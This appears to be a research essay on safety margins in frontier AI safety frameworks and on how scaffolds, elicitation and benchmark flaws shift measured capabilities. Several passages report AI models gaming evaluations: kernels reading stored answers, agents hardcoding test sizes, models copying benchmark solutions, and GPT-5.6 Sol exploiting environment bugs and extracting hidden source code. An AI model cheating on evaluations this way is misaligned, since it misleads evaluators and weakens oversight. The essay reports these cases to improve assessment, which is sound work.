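Assessments now also rely on comparison with earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, states that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. This comparison is a reasonable way to avoid repeating a whole assessment, but it does not refresh the margin. A new scaffold that improved both models equally would leave the comparison true while bringing both closer to the threshold.

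### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, used the same units as Anthropic's early policy. The company aimed to retest its models after every sixfold growth in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. This sixfold figure was the interval between tests, whereas Anthropic's was the size of its buffer. Google DeepMind gave no number for its buffer, but the buffer would have had to be at least sixfold just to cover the growth in compute between tests.

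Google DeepMind's framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and its early-warning evaluations are designed to show when a model might reach one before the next round of tests. The February 2025 version replaced both fixed testing intervals with regular testing and gave each evaluation an alert threshold, set below the critical level, at which the company has to respond. The company said it would test more often or change the alert threshold if progress became too fast for the existing buffer. It also tries to give the model suitable scaffolding during the tests, so that the score reflects systems that people are likely to build with it.

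In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for one of the cyberattack levels, but not the level itself. Google DeepMind thought a revised model might reach the level within a few months, so it sped up its work on safeguards. The buffer worked in this case because the company responded before the model was dangerous. But the company doesn't publish the distance between an alert threshold and the critical level, so outsiders can't compare that distance with the gains from scaffolds.

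The December 2023 draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 version sets no compute threshold. It calls for a new assessment when the company plans to release a more capable model or when it changes how people can use an existing one, for instance by allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights. The second rule is useful because such changes make later gains more likely, but a better scaffold built by outsiders would not necessarily trigger it.

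The same framework sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, or if it speeds up progress for several months to a pace at which a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. High requires stronger security. At Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

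Several of OpenAI's system cards describe their test results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could elicit more capability. To conclude that a model is safely below a threshold, OpenAI therefore has to judge how much more capable the model could prove to be, and its framework does not specify how large an allowance to make for this.

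OpenAI sometimes makes that allowance by classifying a model early. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT Agent as High for biological risks without definite evidence that the model had reached that level. As with Anthropic's early report on sabotage, the developer takes on the burden of safeguards sooner instead of setting a numerical margin.

### The European duty to include a margin

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires a safety framework that meets certain criteria. The Code dates from July 2025, and signing it is voluntary.

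The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Safety and Security chapter, Measure 4.1) requires a developer to decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable and to include a safety margin in that decision. The margin must be appropriate to the risk and account for uncertainty about the model, the assessment and the safeguards. The Code's examples of what to consider include capability improvements after the assessment, under-elicitation during the tests and the accuracy of similar past assessments.

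These examples cover both the elicitation gap and the post-release gain, which most company policies do not separate. The reference to past accuracy is also useful, because a developer whose earlier models gained 15 points after release would find it hard to defend a margin of 5 points for the next one unless it could explain what had changed. But the Code sets no minimum size or unit for the margin, so a developer may express it in compute, months or test scores, or argue without a figure that it is large enough.

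The Code is more specific about elicitation. Developers must match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model, test it with scaffolds and tools like those it will have in use, and guard against it deliberately underperforming. For their most capable models, they must update their reports to the regulator at least every six months. If the risk is unacceptable with the margin included, the developer must strengthen its safeguards and may have to restrict the model or keep it off the market.

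The Act's duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate models itself and fine a developer that breaks the Act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. The Code is only one way of complying with the Act, so a developer that has not signed it can still argue that its own method is adequate.

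California's SB 53 relies on the commitments that large developers make in frameworks they must publish. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A numerical buffer would make some violations easy to identify, which may give companies a reason not to publish one.

| Body | Date | Unit of the margin | Size | What happens when it is used up |
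|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Effective compute | 6×, with retests every 4× or three months | Training pauses unless the next level's safeguards are ready |
| Anthropic | May 2025 | None ("headroom") | Not stated; retests every 4× or six months | Anthropic treats the model as above the threshold |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | None | None; Risk Reports every three to six months | Further analysis and safeguards; a promise to delay only in certain competitive situations |
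| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Lower test score | Not stated; retests every 6× or three months | The company draws up a response plan |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Lower test score (alert threshold) | Not stated; regular retests | The company assesses how close the model is and draws up a response plan |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | None | None; retests after major changes | Stronger security at High; a halt to development at Critical |
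| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | The developer's choice | "Appropriate" to the risk | Stronger safeguards, restrictions or no release |

### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, graded the frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One of their principles is that thresholds should include safety margins, because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. Another is that companies should keep checking whether their safeguards still work, since better scaffolding can change the threat even if the model stays the same.

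Overall scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Google DeepMind's framework scored 25% on its treatment of post-training enhancements, even though the company was one of the few to have built its tests around a safety buffer.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part that covers risk tolerances and thresholds. So a company could improve its thresholds only so far by copying its competitors. Copying would work much better in governance, where the best existing practices add up to 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance rules from older industries, but that methods for analysing AI risks may still need to be developed.

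Stelling and colleagues graded whether a company's documents contain a commitment, not how good the commitment is, and they accept that a company's practice may be better or worse than its documents. Anthropic's score of 34% also predates the 2026 rewrite of its policy. A company can score well on this kind of scale by making a precise promise that it has no means of keeping. Anthropic's 2023 policy, with its sixfold buffer, was more specific about margins than anything the company has published since, but the company's own review found that some of its tests could not have shown whether the buffer was there.

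Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They warn that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat without a change log and reasons. Anthropic did publish plausible reasons for dropping the buffer, but it has not said what evidence would lead it to set a number again.

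## Does the gain shrink as models improve?

A developer that reuses one model's safety margin for the next assumes that both models will gain about the same amount of capability after release. Advocates of a small margin expect newer models to gain less, because developers now train models to have abilities that scaffolds used to provide.

The gain could instead grow, because stronger models may make better use of elaborate scaffolds. Such a scaffold may have the model write a plan for another copy of itself, judge that copy's work or decide which notes to keep. A weak model does these jobs badly, and a bad plan can be worse than none. Simple scaffolding could also lose value while elaborate scaffolding becomes more useful. To find out which effect is larger, researchers have to run weaker and stronger models in the same scaffolds on the same tasks.

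### Five models on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran this kind of comparison with preregistered predictions. GAIA tests general assistants with 466 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace used 53 public questions from level 1 and 86 from level 2, the two easier levels, and planned three attempts at each question with every combination of five models and three scaffolds. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error.

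One scaffold was a plain ReAct loop. In the Planner-Actor-Rater scaffold, the model acts as a planner that lists the next steps, an actor that carries them out, and a rater that accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then follows it from a fresh prompt. These are the level 2 results after Starace removed runs affected by a software fault.

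| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 points |

Starace predicted that more capable models would show smaller gaps, but later rejected that prediction. Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, had the largest gap. The prediction held for the Anthropic models only on the easier questions, where the gaps were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. Extra tool calls can't explain the level 2 gains, because ReAct averaged 22 calls per attempt there, against about 9 and 6 for the other two scaffolds.

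Some results fit the idea that a weak model can't use an elaborate scaffold. Haiku's accuracy on level 1 fell from 46% with ReAct to 23% with the planner-then-executor scaffold, while that scaffold gave Gemini its best score on level 2.

The 28-point gap for Opus is uncertain. Partway through the experiment, Anthropic's servers began returning an error code that the software couldn't read, which spoiled 314 runs, all in the two elaborate scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures cuts the gap to 14 points. Leaving them out assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others. That may be too generous, because the error tended to affect runs long enough that the software had dropped earlier steps from the context, and those runs were probably on harder questions.

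The unequal tools are a bigger problem. ReAct had a web browser that the model had to operate itself, while planner-then-executor and Planner-Actor-Rater had a search tool and a text editor. Starace accepts that any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools, and that only the other two scaffolds allow a clean comparison. The level 2 difference between those two was 26 points for Haiku, 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus, so with equal tools the gap shrank steeply within Anthropic's family. But Gemini, also a strong model, still did 11 points better in planner-then-executor than in Planner-Actor-Rater.

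This doesn't prove that Opus no longer benefits from scaffolds. Starace didn't test a simple loop with the same search tool, so comparing two elaborate scaffolds can't show how much either adds to that loop. A poor set of tools also creates an elicitation gap for an assessor who uses it, though the gap is fairly easy to notice.

Starace also turned off the models' reasoning mode, partly to control costs. Reasoning models learn to plan and check their work before answering, which is much of what the two elaborate scaffolds provide. The experiment therefore left out some of the training that is supposed to make scaffolds redundant, and the gaps might have been smaller with reasoning on. GAIA also has little to do with research engineering. I think Starace's own conclusion, that the gap is "not guaranteed to shrink as models improve", is about the most these data can support.

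### Smaller gaps on coding tasks

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, ICML 2026 workshop) found much smaller differences. Vats and Golev ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source coding scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. A given model's success rate differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. But one scaffold used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

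Each scaffold also had its own typical way of failing, which was the same with both models. Agents in Goose mostly failed through bad reasoning, agents in OpenHands-SDK failed at checking their work or ran out of turns, and agents in OpenCode got stuck in idle loops until time ran out. Later engineering could plausibly remove some of the failures in OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode, so similar scores today don't mean that all three scaffolds have reached the model's limit.

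Part of the disagreement with Starace probably comes from the choice of scaffolds. Vats and Golev compared three established coding agents, whereas Starace compared a default loop with two designs that had different tools. Developers also train their models heavily on coding, which leaves less for a scaffold to add. Starace's headline figure is the best score minus the worst, which can't be negative and so tends to be above zero even when the scaffolds are equally good. For GPT-5.5, no two scaffolds differed significantly in the statistical sense at either level.

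Vats and Golev's study is evidence that the gap can be small on coding tasks, but it can't show whether the gap is shrinking, because it didn't compare weaker and stronger generations of a model.

Tight limits on context or time may also explain why studies disagree. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis compared two scaffolds on the same model. The first supplied the full conversation, while the second shortened old tool results as the context filled up and reacted when the agent stalled or repeated itself. With limits of 20,480 tokens of context and 480 seconds per task, the second scaffold raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks. With a much larger context, the two scaffolds gave similar results on that benchmark. This kind of gain should shrink as models handle longer contexts, but it could return on research projects long enough to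 fill those contexts too.

### When a scaffold suits one model and not another

A scaffold can raise one model's score and lower another's, which makes any trend across models hard to interpret. PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch, gave an early example. It first used a basic scaffold that let the model end the task at any time, and most models often stopped early. It then tried a scaffold that removed this option and told the model to work in small steps.

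| Model | Basic scaffold | Iterative scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

The change nearly doubled o1's score and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by about five points, reversing their ranking. The designers suspected that their new prompts suited OpenAI's models better. These models are long out of date, but the problem has persisted. In preliminary runs for METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 did better in one of METR's own scaffolds and GPT-5 did better in another.

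A more recent example comes from CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published results from a paper's code. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on shared benchmarks, first ran Opus 4.5 in a scaffold called CORE-Agent. Within about a week, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that the model did far better in a scaffold using Claude Code, as they recount in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

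The leaderboard's pages *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code* list Opus 4.5 at 42% in CORE-Agent and 78% in Claude Code. The older Opus 4.1 also scored 42% in Claude Code, so changing the scaffold raised the score as much as moving from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 did. The Claude Code run of Opus 4.5 cost about half as much as the CORE-Agent run, $87 against $169, before any savings from caching. According to the leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, the difference in scores was especially large after the team corrected a few grading errors by hand, so grading also affects the comparison.

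Claude Code already existed when the team ran its first test, so this was an elicitation gap. It appeared on a task close to research, with one of the strongest models of its time, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a strong model will do well in any reasonable scaffold.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

An even larger difference appeared in September 2026, outside research tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules players must discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Testing with the Provider Adapter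 cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness.

More reasoning narrowed the gap between the two harnesses but didn't close it. At the low reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5% in the Standard harness and 98.0% in the Provider Adapter. At the maximum setting, it scored 62.7% and 98.6%.

OpenAI had already made a similar change for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, but the official harness discarded that reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time.

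This complicates the argument that training replaces scaffolds, because training can also make a model depend on a particular kind of scaffold. Tests with a generic scaffold will then underestimate the model. The fix was simple here because OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and Codex. An assessor could avoid this kind of underestimate before release by asking the developer how it runs its own model. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness for a different purpose, to compare models under equal conditions.

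Astra's results also provide some evidence that the gain shrinks as models improve. When ARC Prize let it run code in a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra wrote its own map readers, planners, search programs and notes for each game. People used to build such tools into scaffolds by hand. If models can make them as needed, an assessor who provides a code sandbox and enough budget may already capture much of what a specialised scaffold would add.

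### Whether the next model overtakes the old scaffold

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, found that new models have not made scaffolds irrelevant on SWE-bench. It compared the strongest model in a simple ReAct scaffold with the strongest agent that anyone had built from an existing model. Historically, the newest model in the simple scaffold did not even match the best agent from the previous generation. The difference peaked in late 2024, when scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%.

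An assessor who tested each new model only in a simple loop would therefore have scored it below what people were already achieving with its predecessor. This result also conflicts with sceptics' view, based on METR's 2024 experiment, that better scaffolds add less than a few months of model progress. The two results can both be right, since developers built many specialised scaffolds for SWE-bench, while METR tested one team's general-purpose scaffolding.

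In its most recent tests, AISI saw signs that the two lines were converging. That fits the small differences between minimal and elaborate scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified in 2026. But AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, the benchmark was running out of hard tasks, or scaffold builders had not yet caught up with the newest models. The last possibility affects every comparison of old and new models. Builders have had much less time to develop scaffolds for the newest model, so its gain will look small even if it eventually grows as large as the others.

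### How ceilings distort the comparison

Percentage points also become misleading near the top of a scale. Going from 50% to 58% cuts a model's failures by 16%, while going from 90% to 98%, also an 8-point gain, cuts them by 80%. If a project required success on ten such tasks, each independent of the others, the second improvement would raise the model's chance of finishing from 35% to 82%.

One way to reduce the distortion is to compare odds. If *p* is the success rate, the odds of success are

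odds = p / (1 − p)

A rise from 50% to 58% multiplies the odds by 1.4, while a rise from 90% to 98% multiplies them by 5.4. Starace's regression used odds, so a ceiling in percentage points can't explain the result for Opus. With both levels combined and the faulty runs removed, moving from ReAct to Planner-Actor-Rater multiplied the odds by about 3.3 for Opus, 1.9 for Haiku and 1.2 for GPT-5.5. The difference in tools also affects these figures.

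On ARC-AGI-3, the choice of measure decides whether the gain grew or shrank between OpenAI's two models.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol (13.3% to 38.3%) | GPT-6 Astra (62.7% to 99.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 25.0 | 37.2 |
| New score divided by old | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Share of the missing score recovered | 29% | 99.7% |

The gain grew in points and as a share of the gap to the maximum score, but shrank as a multiple of the old score. The comparison is rough because the two models played different sets of games. Astra can gain at most another tenth of a point on this test, but we can't tell from that limit how much a new scaffold might add on harder problems.

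The strongest models now often reach such ceilings. On a set of cybersecurity tasks, AISI found success rates close to 100% even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Without the limit, the rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers can still learn from such a test by studying other things, such as efficiency, reliability and the relative importance of the model and the scaffold. Success rates alone would hide the scaffold effect that Vats and Golev found, a fortyfold difference in tokens.

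### An experiment that could settle it

To show whether post-release gains are shrinking, researchers would need to compare models the same length of time after release. They could run four successive models from one developer, each in the best scaffolds available at its release and then in the best available a year later. Both sets of runs would need the same tools and budget, with reasoning switched on. They would also have to put equal effort into adapting the scaffolds to each model, because otherwise a poor fit could look like a small gain.

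The tasks should resemble research engineering, as those in RE-Bench do, and vary enough in difficulty that no model scores near 0% or 100%. If the odds ratio between the two sets of runs fell steadily from the oldest model to the newest, assessors would have good reason to reduce the margin for later models. If it stayed level, past gains would remain a fair guide to later ones.

The experiment would have to be large. If every model solved about half the tasks and all runs were independent, the difference between two models' gains would have a 95% margin of error of about 196/√*n* points, where *n* is the number of runs for each combination of model and scaffold. With 50 runs the margin of error is 28 points, and reducing it to 5 points takes more than 1,500 runs. Using the same tasks in both scaffolds would reduce the number somewhat. Developers would also have to keep their old models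 available for researchers to measure a year of later gains.

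## Do benchmark gains bring a model closer to automating research?

A safety margin should cover gains in research ability made after release, which benchmark scores measure only indirectly. Suppose a new scaffold raises a score by 20 points, but only 5 of those points reflect work that a research team could use. An assessor who allows for all 20 sets the margin too high. How much of a benchmark gain carries over to research depends on where the gain came from.

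### How a score can rise without better research

An agent can fit its work to the format of the test. In *AgentKernelArena*, Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex 196 kernel tasks, then tried the finished kernels on input sizes the agents had never seen. When the agents had improved an existing kernel, the speed-up mostly carried over. Kernels written from scratch were much more likely to give wrong answers, because agents often built the visible input sizes into the code. Building in the sizes isn't always a fault, since a developer who trains one model for months knows them in advance and can use a kernel that works only for those sizes.

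Weak scoring can also produce false gains. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes kernels that passed without doing any calculation, because the scoring program read the answer from a part of memory where the correct result was still stored from the reference run. These kernels also looked extremely fast. The lab recommends comparing every result with the limits of the hardware. An H100 GPU needs at least 0.138 milliseconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in a common 16-bit format, so a faster measured time can't be real.

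A scaffold can also raise a score by making many attempts and counting the one that scores best on the benchmark. Eight attempts per competition, for example, doubled o1-preview's medal rate on MLE-bench. Open research questions have no benchmark score to identify the best answer, so extra attempts help only to the extent that the researcher or the agent can recognise it.

### Faulty tests in coding benchmarks

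OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found flaws that make a model look weaker than it is. Of the 138 hard problems it examined, 35.5% had tests that required solution details that the problem never specified, and 18.8% had tests for features that the problem never mentioned. In one case the tests imported a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix failed if it used any other name. A model can also look stronger than it is if it remembers information about the solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them, it recalled the release notes that described the required change.

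Memorized solutions inflate a model's score more than they inflate its post-release gain, because the same weights contain the same solutions before and after release. The gain is suspect only if something new gives the model access to the answers, such as further training on them or a scaffold that lets it look them up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models copied SWE-Bench Pro solutions from the projects' commit histories. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the benchmark for that reason.

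OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a panel of software engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit by a LessWrong forum user, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

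The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would have scored at most 72.6% by the agents' count, or 65.9% by the engineers'. So the top model passed broken tasks worth at least 8 points by the first count, or 14 by the second. Some of these tasks had tests that accepted incomplete fixes, but OpenAI found that problem in only 4.1% to 9.4% of the benchmark. On the rest, the model probably guessed an unstated requirement or already knew the answer.

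### Patches that maintainers would reject

Code can pass a sound test and still be unusable. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the newest were about a year old by October 2026.

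Maintainers don't always agree about good code. They accepted only 68% of the original human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points lower on average than their automated test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches broke other code or didn't solve the problem, and others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

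The maintainers' acceptance rate rose with newer models, so part of the benchmark progress was real. It appeared to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but METR considers the evidence for this gap weak, and the gap was not statistically significant among the leading models alone.

These results don't automatically support a smaller margin. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting and elicitation could fix many of the problems. A scaffold that made the agent follow a project's conventions might make many more of its patches usable without raising its SWE-bench score. If an assessor marks a score down because much of the work isn't usable, the margin has to allow for later scaffolds that make it usable.

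### Kernel speed-ups under stricter checks

Stricter checks have removed some very large speed-ups from KernelBench results. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) gives examples of kernels that passed the benchmark's own checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

But cheating explains only a small part of the fall that Zhang and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5, from 1.43 to 0.88 times the speed of PyTorch. The larger cause was a slow baseline. KernelBench had run PyTorch without TF32, a setting that makes matrix multiplication much faster on modern GPUs with almost no loss of accuracy, so a kernel could look fast just by using TF32. On the benchmark's middle level, turning TF32 on for PyTorch cut GPT-5.5's average speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88, and stricter correctness tests lowered it by only another 0.03. Cheating mattered more on the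 simplest tasks, where the stricter tests alone cut the average from 1.37 to 1.17.

The corrected average also understates how useful the kernels are. GPT-5.5's kernels beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems, and an engineer can keep the PyTorch code for the rest. In BF16, a 16-bit number format for which PyTorch already uses the GPU's fast circuits, the model's average speed-up on the middle level was 1.63. The models also had no chance to compile, time and revise their code. Zhang and colleagues expect such feedback to help, so a scaffold that provided it could still produce a real post-release gain.

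Careless checking can also hide a real gain. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) retested every claimed speed-up in an isolated process. A timing program written for the study let the GPU slow down between trials, and a genuine result was wrongly retracted because of it.

Younesian and colleagues also included 148 kernels that experts had already optimised, most of them from vLLM, a program that many companies use to run language models. The best agent made these 1.31 times as fast (geometric mean), compared with 4.64 times when it replaced plain PyTorch. The smaller figure is a better guide to what an AI developer would gain, because the developer's engineers have already made the easy improvements. METR's KernelAgent started from plain PyTorch, so a margin based on its results would probably overstate the effect on a developer's own kernels.

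### When the model cheats

How evaluators score cheating can change a result more than any scaffold did in the earlier comparisons. When METR counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success instead of failure, the model's time horizon rose from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold.

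METR believes that a scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. A new scaffold could therefore raise a score by encouraging cheating that the assessor misses. It could also raise the score honestly, by discouraging the model from cheating on tasks it can do properly.

Counting these runs as failures could make an upper bound too low, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. When METR left the runs out, it had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The remaining option is to close the loophole and run the task again.

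### Agents on unpublished research questions

These benchmarks all give the agent a defined task and a score, which research often lacks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for the model and separate funds for GPUs to find an answer and write a paper. The original authors then reviewed the agent's work.

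Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. But the agents had done all the engineering. They repaired crashing GPU servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The people running the study had to fix only one fault, which was in the scaffold. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

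The agents showed poor judgement. They started with their most ambitious ideas and dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of rethinking the experiments. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent, even after a 24-hour extension. Larger budgets have raised many benchmark scores, but they help little when an agent stops exploring on the first day.

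A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, failed in much the same ways. The evidence is still limited, since the study covers only two papers. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Many of the collaborators thought a stronger scaffold or model might have done better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test this.

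Kirgis and colleagues found that the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, although they mixed the serious ones with minor complaints. If AI reviewers could reliably tell good research from bad, some open-ended research would become checkable, and developers could train agents against the reviewers' judgements, which might lead to a later capability gain. The study couldn't test whether the reviewers were this reliable, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

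### The parts of research that a computer can check

AI developers may not need agents with good research judgement. People could choose the questions and leave agents to speed up kernels, training code and experiments, where a computer can check the result. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended and how much consists of improving a known measure.

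That share limits how far agents can speed up research. Suppose a fraction *f* of the work is checkable, agents do it *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. Research as a whole then speeds up by

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If half the work is checkable, even infinitely fast agents can only double the pace of research. A fivefold speed-up requires at least 80% of the work to be checkable. If progress is proportional to the pace of research, the twofold and fivefold speed-ups roughly match the acceleration conditions in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, respectively. Developers could raise the limit on the speed-up by changing their methods to make more of the work checkable.

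In July 2026, METR proposed measuring what agents add on such work by their expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent achieves the same improvement as people would with the same money. Agents tend to find the easy improvements quickly and then stall, while people keep making progress, so an agent is better value only for budgets below the horizon.

METR estimated how much work each improvement takes in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The record has fallen from about 45 minutes to under two. The models are tiny by industry standards, but the contest has produced widely adopted ideas, including a training method called Muon. Two leading contributors estimated that they had spent about 140 hours on six records that together saved 9.8% of the training time. From this and other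 estimates, METR settled on about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement.

METR then ran six models as agents, starting from a record set in March 2026, and spent up to $10,000 on each. It retested their solutions many times, because training times vary by chance and an agent that keeps its best result will often keep a lucky one. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had seemed to make progress, but the retests showed none. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a speed-up of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, giving expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. At METR's rate, people could have achieved the same total speed-ups for about $3,750 and $2,500, well under the $10,000 limit.

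The horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human cost, which METR considers very uncertain.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8, expenditure horizon | GPT-5.5, expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

With the newer models, each doubling of spending brought a roughly similar further speed-up, into the thousands of dollars. But the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The rest came from brittle tricks, such as stopping the training as soon as it reached the target. Much of what he would have accepted came from tuning settings, which he thought less useful for other models.

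METR's scaffold was also inefficient. GPU experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR expects a better scaffold to reduce that cost, but doubts it would raise the largest speed-up an agent can reach. If METR is right, post-release improvements here would probably mostly lower the cost of getting the same result, and a benchmark that records only the best score would not show this. The lower cost would still matter to a developer that wants to run thousands of agents.

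Kirgis and colleagues list more favourable results on checkable tasks, including a large automated search by the company Prime Intellect that reportedly beat its human baseline on the NanoGPT speedrun. METR's measure differs because it charges the agent for every experiment. The measure would stop applying if agents' returns no longer fell off faster than people's, because the curves would never cross and there would be no horizon. METR notes that many definitions would count this as automated AI research if it happened across all of frontier AI development.

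### Which gains to count

A gain should count in full if the developer needs that kind of work, the gain holds up on new tasks, and it relies only on checks the developer also has. Faster kernels and training code count once someone has retested them against a realistic baseline. Gains from extra attempts also count, up to the budget the developer would plausibly spend, because the developer can time every candidate.

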